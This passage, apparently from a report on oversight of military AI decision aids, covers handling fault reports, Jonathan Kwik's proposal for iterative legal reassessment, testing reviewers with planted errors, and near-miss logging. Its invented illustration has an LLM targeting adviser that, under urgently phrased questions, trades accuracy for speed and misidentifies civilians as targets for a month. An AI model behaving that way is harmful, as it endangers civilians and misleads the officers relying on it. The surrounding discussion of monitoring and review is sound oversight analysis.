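Replying to reports would take little staff time if there were few of them. At 20 minutes each, 30 replies a week would take ten hours. If a bad update produced 300 reports of the same fault, staff could group them and send everyone one answer. Secrecy makes some replies harder, since the analyst who reported a fault may not be cleared to know how developers fixed it, but staff can still tell her which version fixed it. The reply should go to her post as well as to her, or her successor may never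 see it.

### Kwik's proposal for repeated assessment

Armed forces often re-examine a tool when its software or task changes. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that this is not enough, because people can discover a dangerous fault in a tool that has not changed. He proposes a remedy he calls Iterative Assessment.

He illustrates it with an invented targeting adviser, built on a large language model, that passes its tests. Officers under pressure then start phrasing their questions urgently, and the model starts to favour speed over accuracy. It misidentifies targets for a month before an outside organisation reports that many of them were civilian. A rule requiring a new review after each modification would not have helped, because nobody had modified the model.

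Under Kwik's proposal, legal approval would be provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data from operations and could restrict or withdraw a tool as soon as they learned something important. Since such a review might take longer than a month, units would also monitor the effects of their own attacks, share reports with neighbouring units and pass them up to headquarters. An officer comparing reports from ten platoons could see a pattern in errors that each platoon might dismiss as bad luck.

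Kwik wants commanders to respond cautiously to a problem even before they know its cause. For the targeting adviser, that means suspending it, because they could not safely guess which questions it would answer reliably. Once the cause is known, telling officers to avoid urgent words may not be enough, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation.

The proposal is untested. Kwik notes that commercial software companies already reassess their products in this way, but they can usually measure failures more easily than an army can count mistaken deaths. He also accepts that constant monitoring takes time, money and staff, and that tracking civilian harm after every attack could divert resources from other operations. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) goes further and proposes that independent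 boards investigate every AI-related failure. Routine false detections are far too numerous to investigate individually, so a board would have to focus on serious and recurring errors.

Repeated assessment should cover the users too. The US Navy certifies Aegis ships before they deploy, and a headquarters could likewise retest its reviewers after a major update to the tool or when many of them have been replaced.

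### When the measures do harm

People who know how their superiors measure them can raise their scores without doing better work. The average detection rate at the airport rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. A military test group would need to do the same with its planted errors and keep them secret from the people it tests.

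Reviewers can also find more planted errors by rejecting anything slightly odd. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a team that becomes more suspicious might raise its detection rate from 70 to 90 per cent while rejecting 10 per cent of correct nominations instead of 2 per cent. It would catch 4 more errors and reject 78 more correct nominations. That may be worthwhile in a crowded city but not when rockets are landing on friendly troops. The experts in the *EduPanel* study disputed 10 per cent of correct outputs. If reviewers of these 1,000 nominations had the same detection and false-alarm rates as those experts, about eleven out of twelve objections would be mistaken. Test organisers should therefore also plant outputs known to be correct and count how many reviewers reject. The airport's system could not measure false alarms in this way.

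Keeping an honest log can also harm a unit, because one that records many near misses may look worse than one that records none. The law can also discourage reporting. In Kwik's account, a commander who did not know about a risk lacks the state of mind needed for criminal liability. Once reports have reached him, continuing to use the tool may be unreasonable. Kwik intends this to make commanders act on warnings, but a commander who fears liability could instead discourage people from writing them down.

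Armed forces could reduce this danger by barring commanders from using near-miss records in promotion or discipline, as military aviation does with some safety statements. Full secrecy would go too far, because investigators may need the same log to establish why civilians died. As a compromise, forces could keep the automatic record of inputs, outputs and decisions available to investigators while protecting analysts' own explanations of honest mistakes. A commander who orders staff to stop logging should get no such protection.
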